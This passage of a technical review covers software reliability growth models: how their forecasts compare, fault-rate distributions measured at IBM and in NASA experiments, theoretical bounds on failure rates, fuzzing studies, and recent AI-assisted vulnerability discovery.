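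Using the logarithmic formula every time gave an average error of 65%. Choosing a formula by u-plot gave 83%, choosing by prequential likelihood gave 88%, and the best of the eight rules gave 76%. Nobody could have known beforehand that the logarithmic formula would do best, so a fairer comparison is with picking one of the six formulas at random. That would also have given an average error of 88%. Tracking past accuracy helped very little here, although the averages are sensitive to a few very large overestimates, since a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100%.

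One likely reason is that the tools score forecasts of the next failure, whereas Keiller and Miller wanted counts over a period up to nine times as long as the record. The time to the next failure depends mainly on the current failure rate, which recent data show fairly directly. A long forecast depends much more on the shape of the curve. Littlewood and Strigini's advice is therefore safest for short forecasts, and even those can go wrong. With nine-tenths of the record available, the logarithmic formula's forecasts of the remaining failures were still off by 40% on average. For the last tenth of one project's record, the formula forecast about 10 failures, and 25 occurred.

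### Eight models on fifty data sets

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro (2013) ran a larger comparison, on 50 data sets, in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*. Of these, 22 came from system testing of commercial and other closed-source software, 10 from such software in use, and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted eight models to the first two-thirds of each data set and forecast the rest. The table shows the number of data sets on which a model fitted the first two-thirds well (an R² of at least 0.9) and also forecast the final number of defects to within 10%.

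| Model | System test (22) | In use (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Generalized Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Musa and Okumoto's curve, the only one of the eight that never levels off, shows most clearly that a curve can fit well but forecast poorly. When fitted to complete data sets, it had an R² above 0.9 on all 50, but it met the forecasting test on only 18. It did best on the system-test data, as the logarithmic formula had for Keiller and Miller. Among the open-source projects, it met the test on only one and tended to forecast too many defects.

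S-shaped curves did better on open-source projects, with Gompertz ahead on 8 of the 18 data sets. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users may be slow to react to a new release, so few bugs would be reported at first. For 12 of these data sets they counted bug reports by date, so the curve partly reflects how many people were using the software and reporting bugs. They describe Gompertz and the inflection S-shaped curve as good predictors for all the open-source data sets, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts of 8 and 7 out of 18.

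A 10% margin on the final total is also generous, because the total includes every defect found before the forecast. In one of Keiller and Miller's data sets, 50 of the 53 failures occurred in the first two-fifths of the record. A forecast of no further failures at that point would have missed all three remaining failures and still been within 6% of the final total.

### Neural networks trained on other records

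A neural network doesn't need a formula for the growth curve, but it needs to learn from many failure records, which companies rarely publish. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, therefore generated artificial records from four classical formulas, including Goel and Okumoto's, using random parameters and a little added noise. They selected the records whose shapes resembled the project they wanted to forecast, and trained a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, to predict the next cumulative defect count from the previous eight. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast as far as needed.

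The study tested its method on 60 real data sets by giving the network the first half of each and having it predict the second. It compared these predictions with those from the same kind of network trained on real records from other projects, and with those from whichever of six classical models best fitted the first half.

| Method | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on artificial records | 11.9 |
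| Network trained on other projects' records | 12.6 |
| Network trained on both | 14.2 |
| Best-fitting classical model | 15.5 |

The network trained on artificial records beat the classical choice on 38 projects, lost on 21 and tied on one. The improvement is real but modest, and the comparison probably favors the network. The six classical models did not include Musa and Okumoto's. Kim and colleagues chose among the six by fit, which is a poor guide to forecasts, and tuned the noise and length of the artificial records on the same 60 projects they used for scoring. The errors are again in cumulative totals.

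With three times as many artificial training records, the median percentage error fell to 9.8, but the median root-mean-square error, which is measured in defects and penalizes large misses, rose from 14.5 to 18.9. The network also produces a single path without probabilities, so checking it with a u-plot or a prequential likelihood requires first adding a probability distribution around the path.

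The newer results support Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that the best model changes from project to project. Even the network predicted less accurately than a classical formula on about a third of the projects. Their other conclusion, that analysts can learn which model to trust, has less support beyond short forecasts, and neither of the newer comparisons tested it by tracking accuracy failure by failure.

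### Forecasts far beyond the data

The software researcher Derek Jones reviewed the field in February 2025. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) gives his view that no model yet does better than a worst-case estimate of the chance of a fault in an hour of operation. He also told a mailing list on system safety that he had found no paper comparing the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied that he had published ways to make this comparison about forty years earlier, but agreed that published data were still scarce. He thought the many newer models were only very slightly more accurate.

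A model's forecasts can be checked only while the program fails often enough to supply data. Each failure adds one point to the u-plot, which compares predicted with observed times between failures. A program with a mean time to failure of 100 hours supplies 20 points in about 2,000 hours, but at one failure per million hours the same check would take about 20 million hours. A model's good record therefore comes from the period when the program was still failing fairly often.

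The failure rate far in the future depends on faults too rare to have caused a failure during the observed period, like the hundred extra ones in the earlier Goel-Okumoto example. Recalibration can't correct for them because it uses only past prediction errors.

Bad fixes also matter more in more reliable programs. If a repair introduces a new fault that causes 0.001 failures per hour, it barely changes the failure rate of a program that fails once an hour, but it makes a program that fails once in a million hours fail about a thousand times as often. Most growth models either assume perfect repair or average over such setbacks, which makes their forecasts worthless for the second program but has little effect on those for the first.

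Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard growth models as suitable only for relatively modest reliability goals. They attribute this limit to the shortage of evidence rather than to the models, and argue that no gain in predictive accuracy can overcome it. The neural networks have the same limit. Kim and colleagues ended each artificial record once it contained 95% of its defects, so the network was not trained on the last 5%, which matter most for a program meant to run for years without failing.

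## How unequal faults are in how often they cause failures

Ordinary debugging is a poor way to measure how often a fault causes failures, because programmers remove the fault after its first failure and so observe it only once. Better measurements require repeated failures from the same fault. IBM had data on these in the 1980s because many customers ran copies of the same programs. Researchers working for NASA produced similar data in the laboratory by putting faults back after fixing them.

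### Five thousand years between failures

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied nine of the company's large software products to find out whether, when one customer runs into a fault, all the others should install the fix. Adams called this preventive service. The alternative, corrective service, is to fix a fault only after it causes trouble.

He assumed that each fault causes failures at random, at its own constant rate, and estimated the distribution of these rates from customers' problem reports. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years would almost never show up on a single machine, but it should cause about one failure across a thousand machines running for five years.

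Adams sorted the known faults in one of the products into eight classes by estimated failure rate, with each class's rate about a third of the one above it. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Average use between failures from one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 43% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 10% |
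| 160 years | 10.3% | 6% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 2% |
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |

The faults in the top two rows, fewer than 2% of the total, cause about two-thirds of the failures. The bottom row holds about a third of the faults, which together cause less than 1% of the failures. That row's share of the faults was close to a third for all nine products.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for some hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer should install fixes for most newly found faults only after those faults caused trouble. Fixes take work to prepare and install, and some introduce new faults. For a customer who will run the product for another ten years, fixing a fault in the top row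 prevents about six failures, while fixing one in the bottom row prevents 0.002 on average. Fixes for bottom-row faults therefore cause more failures than they prevent if more than one in 500 causes a failure of its own.

The bottom rows are less certain than the top ones. A fault's rate can be estimated only roughly from one or two failures among all customers, so the estimates there depend heavily on the power-law distribution that Adams fitted.

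### Putting the faults back

Boeing's computing subsidiary ran two sets of experiments for NASA. Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported the first in *Software reliability*, and Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) reported the second in *Software Reliability*. Across the two sets, five programmers wrote small programs for problems such as missile tracking and earth-satellite geometry. Once a program had passed a few fixed tests, the experimenters fed it random inputs and compared its output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. When the program failed, they recorded which fault was responsible and how many inputs had passed since the last failure, then fixed the fault before continuing. They did 50 of these runs for each program, each time starting with the original faults and new random inputs.

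A fault's estimated rate is the number of runs in which it caused a failure divided by the total number of executions with the fault in place. One of the satellite programs, written in assembly language by a programmer with over 20 years of experience, had 15 known faults. The most frequent one caused a failure on 47% of inputs. The three rarest each caused one failure in about 250,000 executions, so the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The two most frequent faults account for 95% of the sum of all the rates, and the ten rarest for less than 0.2%.

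For the same program, the failure rate fell as follows:

| Faults fixed | Failures per 1,000 executions | Natural logarithm of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 704 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 407 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 40 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 25 | −3.7 |
| 4 | 9.8 | −4.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | −6.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −6.8 |
| 7 | 0.33 | −8.0 |
| 8 | 0.76 | −7.2 |

The last figure comes from only the 15 runs that reached a ninth failure. Apart from that, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line, by about 1 per fix, so each fix divides the rate by somewhat less than 3. Across the two studies the slope ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5, excluding two problems that seem to have been too easy to produce many faults. With a slope of 0.5, each fix leaves 61% of the failure rate, and with a slope of 1.5, it leaves 22%.

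Musa and Okumoto's model gives a straight line on this scale, with θ as its steepness. If all faults caused failures equally often, as Jelinski and Moranda assumed, the logarithm of the failure rate would fall faster and faster as faults were removed. Nagel and Skrivan concluded that the wide variation in fault rates invalidated many of the popular models of their time.

The line is only approximate, though. In one missile-tracking program, the failure rate fell from 6% after three fixes to 0.08% after four. A forecast that extended the line from the earlier failures was 30 times too high. Nagel and colleagues made 15 such forecasts, and only eight fell within the 95% confidence interval for the rate they later observed.

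The slope varied less than expected. Four programmers solved the missile-tracking problem, and the most experienced programmer's program started with a failure rate of 0.13%, compared with 15% to 98% for the others. Once fixing started, though, the four lines had similar slopes. With so few programmers, this is only weak evidence that experience affects the starting point more than the slope.

Changing the operational profile also changed individual fault rates much more than the overall pattern. The experimenters reran two of the satellite programs with input locations concentrated near the equator instead of spread evenly over the globe. One fault that had caused a failure about once in 100 executions caused none in about 6,400. Another caused failures more than five times as often as before. In both programs, the failure rate still fell in a recognizably similar way as fixes accumulated.

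### A second laboratory, and faults that interact

Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, repeated the procedure at another institute with three programs for the radar problem that Knight and Leveson's students also worked on. They ran each program 100 times, with up to 10,000 inputs per run. One program had a single known fault. In the other two, the logarithm of the failure rate again fell almost linearly. One of them went from failing on 81% of inputs to about three in 100,000 after seven rounds of fixes. For both of these programs, a statistical test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that all faults had the same failure rate.

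They also found pairs of faults whose failure rates could not be separated. To study one pair, they ran three versions of a program on the same 1.7 million inputs: one with only the first fault, one with only the second and one with both.

| Faults present | Failures |
|---|---|
| First only | 1,607 |
| Second only | 1,502 |
| Both | 5,021 |

If the faults had acted independently, the version with both would have failed only on inputs that made one of the other two versions fail, and there were 1,975 of those. But 4,990 of its failures came from inputs that both of the other versions handled correctly. Fixing either fault would have prevented all 4,990, so it is unclear which fault to attribute them to. The version with both faults also succeeded on 1,944 inputs that made at least one of the single-fault versions fail, so a correct fix could cause failures on inputs that had worked before.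 Dunham and Lauterbach did not know how common such pairs are.

Few researchers have put in this much effort since. In The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*, Derek Jones says he thinks the evidence-based state of the art has not moved beyond Nagel and Skrivan's 1982 report.

### Ten faults, each a tenth as frequent as the last

Suppose a program has ten independent faults. The first causes 0.1 failures per hour, the second 0.01, and so on down to the tenth, which causes one failure in ten billion hours, or over a million years. The program's failure rate is then:

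0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 0.111… failures per hour

The first fault causes 90% of the failures and the second 9%, which leaves 1% for the other eight. If all ten faults had the same rate, any two of them would together cause 20%.

The NASA programs were less extreme. If each fault in a long list has *r* times the failure rate of the one before, the first *k* faults cause a share of 1 − *r*ᵏ of all failures. With slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, *r* lies between 0.61 and 0.22, so the first two faults cause between 63% and 95% of failures. When programmers remove such faults in turn, how fast reliability improves depends on each fault's share of failures and how long it takes to appear.

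### Three candidate shapes

Researchers have proposed three main shapes for the distribution of fault rates. They are easiest to compare when faults are sorted into classes by rate, with rates in each class a tenth of those in the class before. In a geometric sequence, every class holds about the same number of faults. Under a power law of the kind Adams used, each class holds more faults than the one before, by a constant factor. In a log-normal distribution, where the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, the number of faults per class rises, peaks and then falls as the rates decrease. In Miller's family of models, the geometric sequence is the borderline case at which the power law's constant factor drops to one.

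The geometric sequence was first an observed pattern, which fitted the NASA experiments and several older telecommunications projects at Siemens. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, built a growth model on it. They suggested that the ratio between neighboring rates might depend on how many branches a program has, but they did not derive it. They compared their model's forecasts with those of four established models on five data sets. Their model's accuracy varied less between projects, but on each project at least one other model did better. These results make the geometric sequence a reasonable assumption, but they don't show that it is correct.

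R. E. Mullen proposed a fuller explanation for the log-normal in general form in 1998, and Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) worked it out for the structure of a program in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. To reach the block of code that contains a fault, a program must take the right turn at each of *B* branches, so how often the block runs is the product of *B* probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the sum of many independent random quantities tends toward a bell curve. The chance that running the faulty block produces a failure adds one more term to the sum.

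In Bishop and Bloomfield's simulation, each branch probability was equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a probability has a variance of 1, so the logarithm of the product of *B* branch probabilities has a standard deviation σ of exactly √*B*, slightly more than the 0.84√*B* they give. With nine branches, σ is 3. Two faults one standard deviation above and below the middle then differ in rate by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and the most frequent 2% of faults cause about 83% of all failures.

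The derivation also explains why very different programs might have similar distributions. Doubling the size of a tree of branches makes it only one level deeper, and σ grows with the square root of the depth. Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives σ as 2.7 for a program with 1,000 branches and 3.8 for one with a million. Mullen's fits to seven IBM and Stratus products, some of them operating systems, gave σ values between 2.5 and 3.6.

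Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of over 10,000 lines that sets up antenna arrays for the European Space Agency. Earlier researchers had documented the program's faults in enough detail to make them easy to put back. The rates at which its blocks ran were close to log-normal, with σ around 2.5, although the fit was poor at both ends. Bishop and Bloomfield attributed the poor fit partly to loops, which run some blocks many times per input, and partly to a long central thread of code that runs once on every input. The measured failure rates of 28 faults also roughly matched the prediction.

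In the same simulation, blocks only one or two branches deep had rates that approximately followed a power law, so shallow branching may be the law's origin. However, large programs branch much more deeply, so this does not convincingly explain Adams's data. Bishop and Bloomfield report that Mullen's log-normal fitted those data better than Adams's own power law did.

Adams's table partly shows why. Under a pure power law, the share of faults would grow by the same factor from each row to the next. Instead, it roughly doubles with each row in the middle of the table but grows by a factor of only 1.2 between the last two rows. A log-normal flattens like this near its peak, but a power law would also appear to flatten if customers had not yet found most of the rarest faults.

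In November 2025, Jones analyzed fixes to 53 releases of the Linux kernel for The Shape of Code. From 200 days after a release, the total number of fixes roughly followed a power law, growing as the cube root of the number of days. In Duane's model, a power law of fault rates would produce this growth. But the model assumes constant use of unchanging code. The number of people running a kernel release changes over the years, and developers keep replacing code, so these changes may affect the exponent as much as the faults do.

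Small samples can't distinguish between the three candidate distributions. Suppose a program has 15 faults with rates drawn from a log-normal distribution with σ equal to 3. On average, the rates of the middle nine would be spaced by factors of 1.6 to 1.8, close enough to constant to look like a geometric sequence. Only the few faults at each end would be farther apart, and the NASA experiments never had more than 17 valid faults in one program. All the measurements rule out equal rates, but none shows which unequal distribution is right. The three candidates differ most in how many very rare faults they predict.

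### Faults missing from the sample

These data sets all leave out the faults that never caused a failure. In the satellite program with 15 known faults, a fault with a failure rate of one in a million executions would have had about a 22% chance of appearing during the 250,000 executions. If it appeared once, its estimated rate would be one in 250,000, four times too high. The sample therefore contains too few rare faults, and the rarest ones in it tend to look more frequent than they are.

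One of Dunham and Lauterbach's programs contained such a fault. It caused no failures in any of the program's 100 runs, and they noticed it only while running 12 million extra inputs to study interacting faults. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the other versions of the antenna program against a supposedly correct one, which crashed on about 1% of inputs. They could not find the cause, so they left those inputs out, and the 28 faults do not include whatever faults caused the crashes.

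Studies also miss faults that cause failures very often, because programmers remove them before anyone starts counting. The earlier a study begins, the more of these faults it includes. The NASA programs had to pass their fixed tests first, and Adams's products had gone through IBM's testing before any customer ran them. Testing may also find more of the faults in code that runs often, which would leave rarely used code with more than its share of the remaining faults. Bishop and Bloomfield assume in their derivation that faults are equally likely in every block. Their 28 faults were consistent with that, but a sample that small could easily fail to show a moderate difference.

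User reports are also weak evidence of how often a fault causes failures, because estimating that rate requires repeated reports of the same fault. People who encounter a fault many times usually report it once or not at all, and some reporting systems discourage duplicates. According to The Shape of Code, only about 7% of the problems reported to KDE, a large open-source project, were duplicates.

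In April 2026, Jones concluded that counting the repeat reports between one new fault and the next cannot give a useful estimate of how many faults remain unseen. Repeats become more common as fewer unseen faults remain, but the count varies too much at random. Jones calculated that if fault rates follow an exponential distribution and users have reported 50 of a program's 100 faults, an average of three repeats should arrive before the next new fault, with a standard deviation of 3.6, which is larger than the average itself.

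## Why each further fix buys less reliability

Random testing tends to find frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. A fault that causes φ failures per hour takes 1/φ hours to appear, on average, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by φ. The reduction per hour of testing is therefore φ². If one fault causes failures at a tenth of another's rate, the reduction per hour is a hundredth as large.

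In the program with ten faults, each a tenth as frequent as the last, the most frequent fault takes about 10 hours to appear. Fixing it raises the MTTF from 9 hours to 90. The next fault takes about 100 hours to appear, and fixing it raises the MTTF to 900 hours. Each fix multiplies the MTTF by about ten, but the fault it removes takes ten times as long to appear as the one before.

### A command and control system under test

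In an example from the testing of a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini used a growth model to estimate the MTTF at intervals during debugging. The last column of the table is 1,000 divided by the MTTF.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated MTTF | Failures per 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 3.5 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 1.3 |
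| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 0.95 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, test time rose 11.7-fold while the mean time to failure rose only 3.65-fold. The 30 fixes after the 40th failure lowered the failure rate by about 1.2 per 1,000 units of time. The last 30 fixes lowered it by about 0.34 and took more than three times as long.

These results come from one program. The MTTFs are also estimates, so part of the pattern may come from the model. Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their other work.

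### The most that N faults can contribute

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on a program's failure rate that depends only on how many faults the program had at the start and how long people have used and debugged it, so no failure data is needed. The assumptions are essentially those of Miller's family of models, including a stable operational profile and perfect repair.

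After *t* hours, the average contribution of a fault with rate φ is its rate times the probability that nobody has found it yet:

φe^(−φ*t*)

After testing, the average contribution of a fault to the software's failure rate is small for very frequent faults, because testers have almost certainly found them, and for very rare faults, because they hardly ever cause failures. After 1,000 hours of testing, a fault with a rate of 0.01 per hour contributes an average of 0.0000005 failures per hour. A fault with a rate of 0.001 contributes 0.00037, and one with a rate of 0.0001 contributes 0.00009.

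To find the worst possible rate, differentiate with respect to φ. The derivative is (1 − φ*t*)e^(−φ*t*), which is zero when φ = 1/*t*. A fault with that rate contributes 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718, and no other fault can contribute more. For *N* faults, the expected failure rate therefore satisfies

λ(*t*) ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 0.0037 failures per hour, or about one failure every 270 hours. Using the bound to guarantee no more than one failure per billion hours would take 37 billion hours of use, or about 4.2 million years. Many copies of a program can share those hours, but only if every fault found in any copy is fixed in all of them.

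The bound holds for any mixture of fault rates, but a program reaches it at time *t* only if every fault has a rate of 1/*t*. A program with a hundred faults, each with a rate of 0.001 per hour, would reach the bound at 1,000 hours and be far below it at 10,000.

The bound also applies to the average failure rate over many possible debugging histories, so the rate in any one history can exceed it. If the program has a single fault with the worst possible rate, that fault has a 37% chance of remaining. The failure rate is e times the bound if the fault remains and zero if it doesn't. With 100 such faults, about 37 remain, give or take 5, so the actual failure rate is above the bound about half the time, but rarely by more than a quarter.

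Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, adjust the formula for imperfect diagnosis. If a fault causes *d* failures on average before programmers correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*t*). Needing three failures per fault raises the bound as much as starting with three times as many faults.

A change in how people use the program can do more damage. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* gives the example of a small program with a main block of code and two branches, all the same length. If testers send 99% of inputs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users divide their inputs evenly, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and the bound for the whole program rises 17-fold. If the testers had divided their inputs evenly, no change in how often users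 took each branch would have raised the bound.

Bishop also compares the bound with field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch. Its reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use, possibly because it had moved from field trials to full operation. After such a change in use, the bound no longer applies, but the failure rate eventually falls below *N*/(e*t*) again with enough use and repair under the new conditions.

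### From an upper limit to a *k*/*t* law

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, make the stronger claim that the failure rate of a large system is close to *k*/*t*, for some constant *k*, over a wide range of *t*, rather than just below a limit of this form. If so, doubling the test time would halve the failure rate and double the MTTF.

Their argument starts with an upper limit. Let *N*(*t*) be the expected number of faults left after time *t*. Every failure leads to a fix, so *N* falls at the rate λ. The derivative of λ*t* + *N*(*t*) is then *t* times the derivative of λ. Because λ only falls, λ*t* + *N*(*t*) can't rise above its starting value, the initial number of faults. It follows that

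λ*t* ≤ *N*(0) − *N*(*t*)

The right-hand side is the expected number of faults found so far. This part of the argument is sound, because a failure rate that has only fallen can't be higher than its average to date.

Brady and colleagues get from the limit to an approximate equality by writing λ*t* = *k* − *g*(*t*), where *g* is between 0 and *k*. They argue that *g* can't keep growing as a power of *t*, because it would exceed *k*. If *g* shrinks as a power of *t*, it soon becomes negligible, and if it changes very slowly, it is effectively a constant that can be absorbed into *k*. That leaves λ ≈ *k*/*t*.

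This reasoning doesn't rule out a program whose faults all have the same rate. In that case, λ*t* rises to a peak and then falls exponentially toward zero, so *g* approaches *k*, and absorbing it leaves a constant of zero. Brady and colleagues rely on the experience that large systems are very hard to debug, which suggests that the constant isn't zero.

Even a large program's failure rate can depart from the *k*/*t* law for a long time. Under that law, the test time divided by the MTTF would stay constant. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, this ratio rose throughout the period they observed, from 22 to about 70, though it can't rise forever.

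The *k*/*t* law is therefore a claim about how fault rates are distributed. Suppose the number of faults with rates near φ is proportional to 1/φ, with constant *k*. The failure rate is then

λ(*t*) = ∫ φ × (*k*/φ) × e^(−φ*t*) dφ = *k*/*t*

where the integral runs over all positive rates. This distribution is a continuous version of the geometric sequence that fitted the NASA experiments, and *k* is the number of faults for each factor of e in the rate. If faults become more numerous than this at lower rates, the failure rate falls more slowly than *k*/*t*, and if they become less numerous, it falls faster.

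Brady and colleagues find partial support for their law in the IBM data that Adams collected. For the rarer faults, the density was close to the 1/φ it requires. For the more frequent ones, it was closer to 1/φ^1.5, which would make the failure rate fall only as 1/√*t*. Littlewood and Strigini's system improved at about that rate. Its MTTF rose 3.65-fold as *t* grew 11.7-fold, and the square root of 11.7 is 3.4. With a log-normal distribution, a program's failure rate could fall roughly as 1/√*t*, then as *k*/*t*, and then faster once testers had found most of its faults.

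A failure rate can also follow *k*/*t* while staying well below *N*/(e*t*). In the NASA satellite program with 15 known faults, each fix reduced the logarithm of the failure rate by about 1, so *k* was about 1, whereas the general bound for 15 faults is 5.5/*t*. For log-normal fault rates, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a tighter bound of *N*/(√(2π)σ*t*). With σ between 2 and 3, as in many real programs, this is 1.8 to 2.8 times lower than the general bound. The general bound is too pessimistic by a modest factor in these cases, but this matters little when the target is one failure in a billion hours, because reaching that rate would take a billion hours of testing even with *k* equal to 1.

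When *k* is 1, the MTTF equals the test time. Brady and colleagues describe this as the best anyone can expect from a given amount of testing, but their inequality doesn't establish that. It sets an upper limit on the failure rate, so a program with a small *k* or few faults can have a longer MTTF.

If the law holds, rarely used code adds as much to a program's failure rate as frequently used code. A component that runs in one test out of a hundred gets a hundredth of the testing of one that runs in every test, so it is a hundred times as likely to fail each time it runs. But it runs only a hundredth as often, so the two effects cancel. Similarly, reusing well-tested components helps only up to a point, because the new code around them soon accounts for most of the failures.

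### Four years of processor time

Fuzzing provides a much larger body of evidence. A fuzzer is a program that generates inputs largely at random and feeds them to another program to try to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that finding linearly more bugs required exponentially more machines. If twice as many machines find one more bug in a day, finding ten more in a day takes about a thousand times as many machines.

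They illustrate this with Google, which had been fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stopped finding new bugs, so Google used 100 times as many for a month and found five critical ones. After Google fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by treating, for example, 32 machines as one machine working 32 times as fast, so a crash after 32 minutes counted as a crash after one. They assumed that coordinating the machines added no overhead, which makes the results optimistic. Because they converted machines into time, their finding is that the number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of testing time. Differentiating a logarithm gives a discovery rate of *k*/*t*, which is the law that Brady and colleagues proposed and the long-run behavior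 of Musa and Okumoto's model. For vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could exploit), a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

However, the bug counts are weak evidence about the faults within any one program. One of the fuzzers stops at the first crash, so each of its runs could contribute at most one bug, and Böhme and Falk added up the results from many programs. The logarithmic pattern could come partly from some programs being much easier to crash than others.

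Within single programs, the fuzzers also generally needed exponentially more computing power to reach new code, and sometimes the need grew even faster. For Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. A fuzzer can reach code without finding its faults, however. Fuzzers also don't follow the operational profile, so these results describe how hard new bugs are to find, not how often users would meet them.

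Böhme and Falk used simulations to show when to expect the logarithmic pattern. They spread the chances of finding each bug evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is the 1/φ distribution again. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines found nearly the same number of additional bugs. With only one bug, the chance of finding it initially rose almost in proportion to the number of machines. They note that their law fails if only one bug is left or if all bugs are equally easy to find.

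### A few equal faults

Testing can quickly remove a small set of faults with similar failure rates. Ten faults with rates of 0.01 per hour each give a program an initial failure rate of 0.1 per hour. After 100 hours, the expected rate is 0.037, equal to Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. After 1,000 hours, it is 0.0000045, about 800 times below the bound, and the chance that any of the ten faults remains is about one in 2,200. Brady and colleagues accept that small systems can improve exponentially like this.

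It is hard to know that a program has no other faults, because early failure data contain so little information about rare ones. An eleventh fault with a rate of 0.0001 per hour would probably cause no failure in the first 1,000 hours, but on average it would contribute about 20 times as much to the failure rate at that point as the other ten combined.

### Finding faults without waiting for failures

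Returns diminish when people find faults by waiting for them to cause failures. Someone reading the code can notice a fault that would cause one failure in 5,000 years as easily as one that would cause a failure every day. If inspection removes half of a program's faults regardless of their rates, it halves the expected failure rate. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, halving the number of faults, *N*, lowers the failure rate bound as much as doubling the test time.

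Mathematical proof can go further by ruling out whole classes of faults, but it covers only the properties that someone has specified and proved. Bishop and Bloomfield extend their bound to programs that probably contain no faults, where *N* is less than 1. If a program has a 10% chance of containing a fault, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, regardless of how long it runs or how long it was tested.

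Very low failure rates still require a great deal of inspection or proof. For the bound to reach one failure in a billion hours after 10,000 hours of testing, *N* would have to be about 0.000027. The chance of the program containing even one fault could then be no more than about one in 37,000, and evidence other than the test record would have to justify that figure.

A better test method is another way to counter diminishing returns. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, several replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that better ways of generating inputs and using feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree that developing better fuzzers makes more sense than adding machines. In the model, a fault's detection rate depends on the test method, so a fault that is rare under one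 method may be common under another. Brady and colleagues describe the same effect with people. After one tester reaches the point of diminishing returns, a new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly.

AI systems that read code have recently produced this effect on a large scale. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Until then, Mozilla had relied heavily on fuzzing, which covers some parts of the code much better than others. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each of which could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

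Two smaller studies suggest the same. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with a fuzzer. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects on OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing platform. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) used AI agents to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, for bugs similar to known ones. The agents found 40, including three duplicates, and several were complex logic errors that ordinary fuzzers struggle to find. The study leaves open whether the method is cost-effective.

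These results show that difficulty finding new bugs with one method is weak evidence that few remain. They don't yet show whether the new methods will also have diminishing returns, because testing this requires repeated searches of the same code with the same model. If some faults are much harder than others for a model to detect, its rate of discovery should fall too.

Mozilla is more optimistic and writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its main evidence is that the model could find every category of vulnerability that human experts can, and had found none that an elite researcher could not have found. This is encouraging about the kinds of bugs the model can find, but it doesn't show how many bugs the model missed. Even a finite number of faults can take an impractically long time to find, as Musa and Okumoto's curve illustrates.

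Finding vulnerabilities may also do little for reliability in ordinary use. An attacker picks the input that triggers a fault, so a vulnerability can be dangerous even if no ordinary user ever triggers it. Fixing 271 of them could make a browser much safer from attack but leave its everyday failure rate almost unchanged.

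## How many defects remain in mature, heavily tested software

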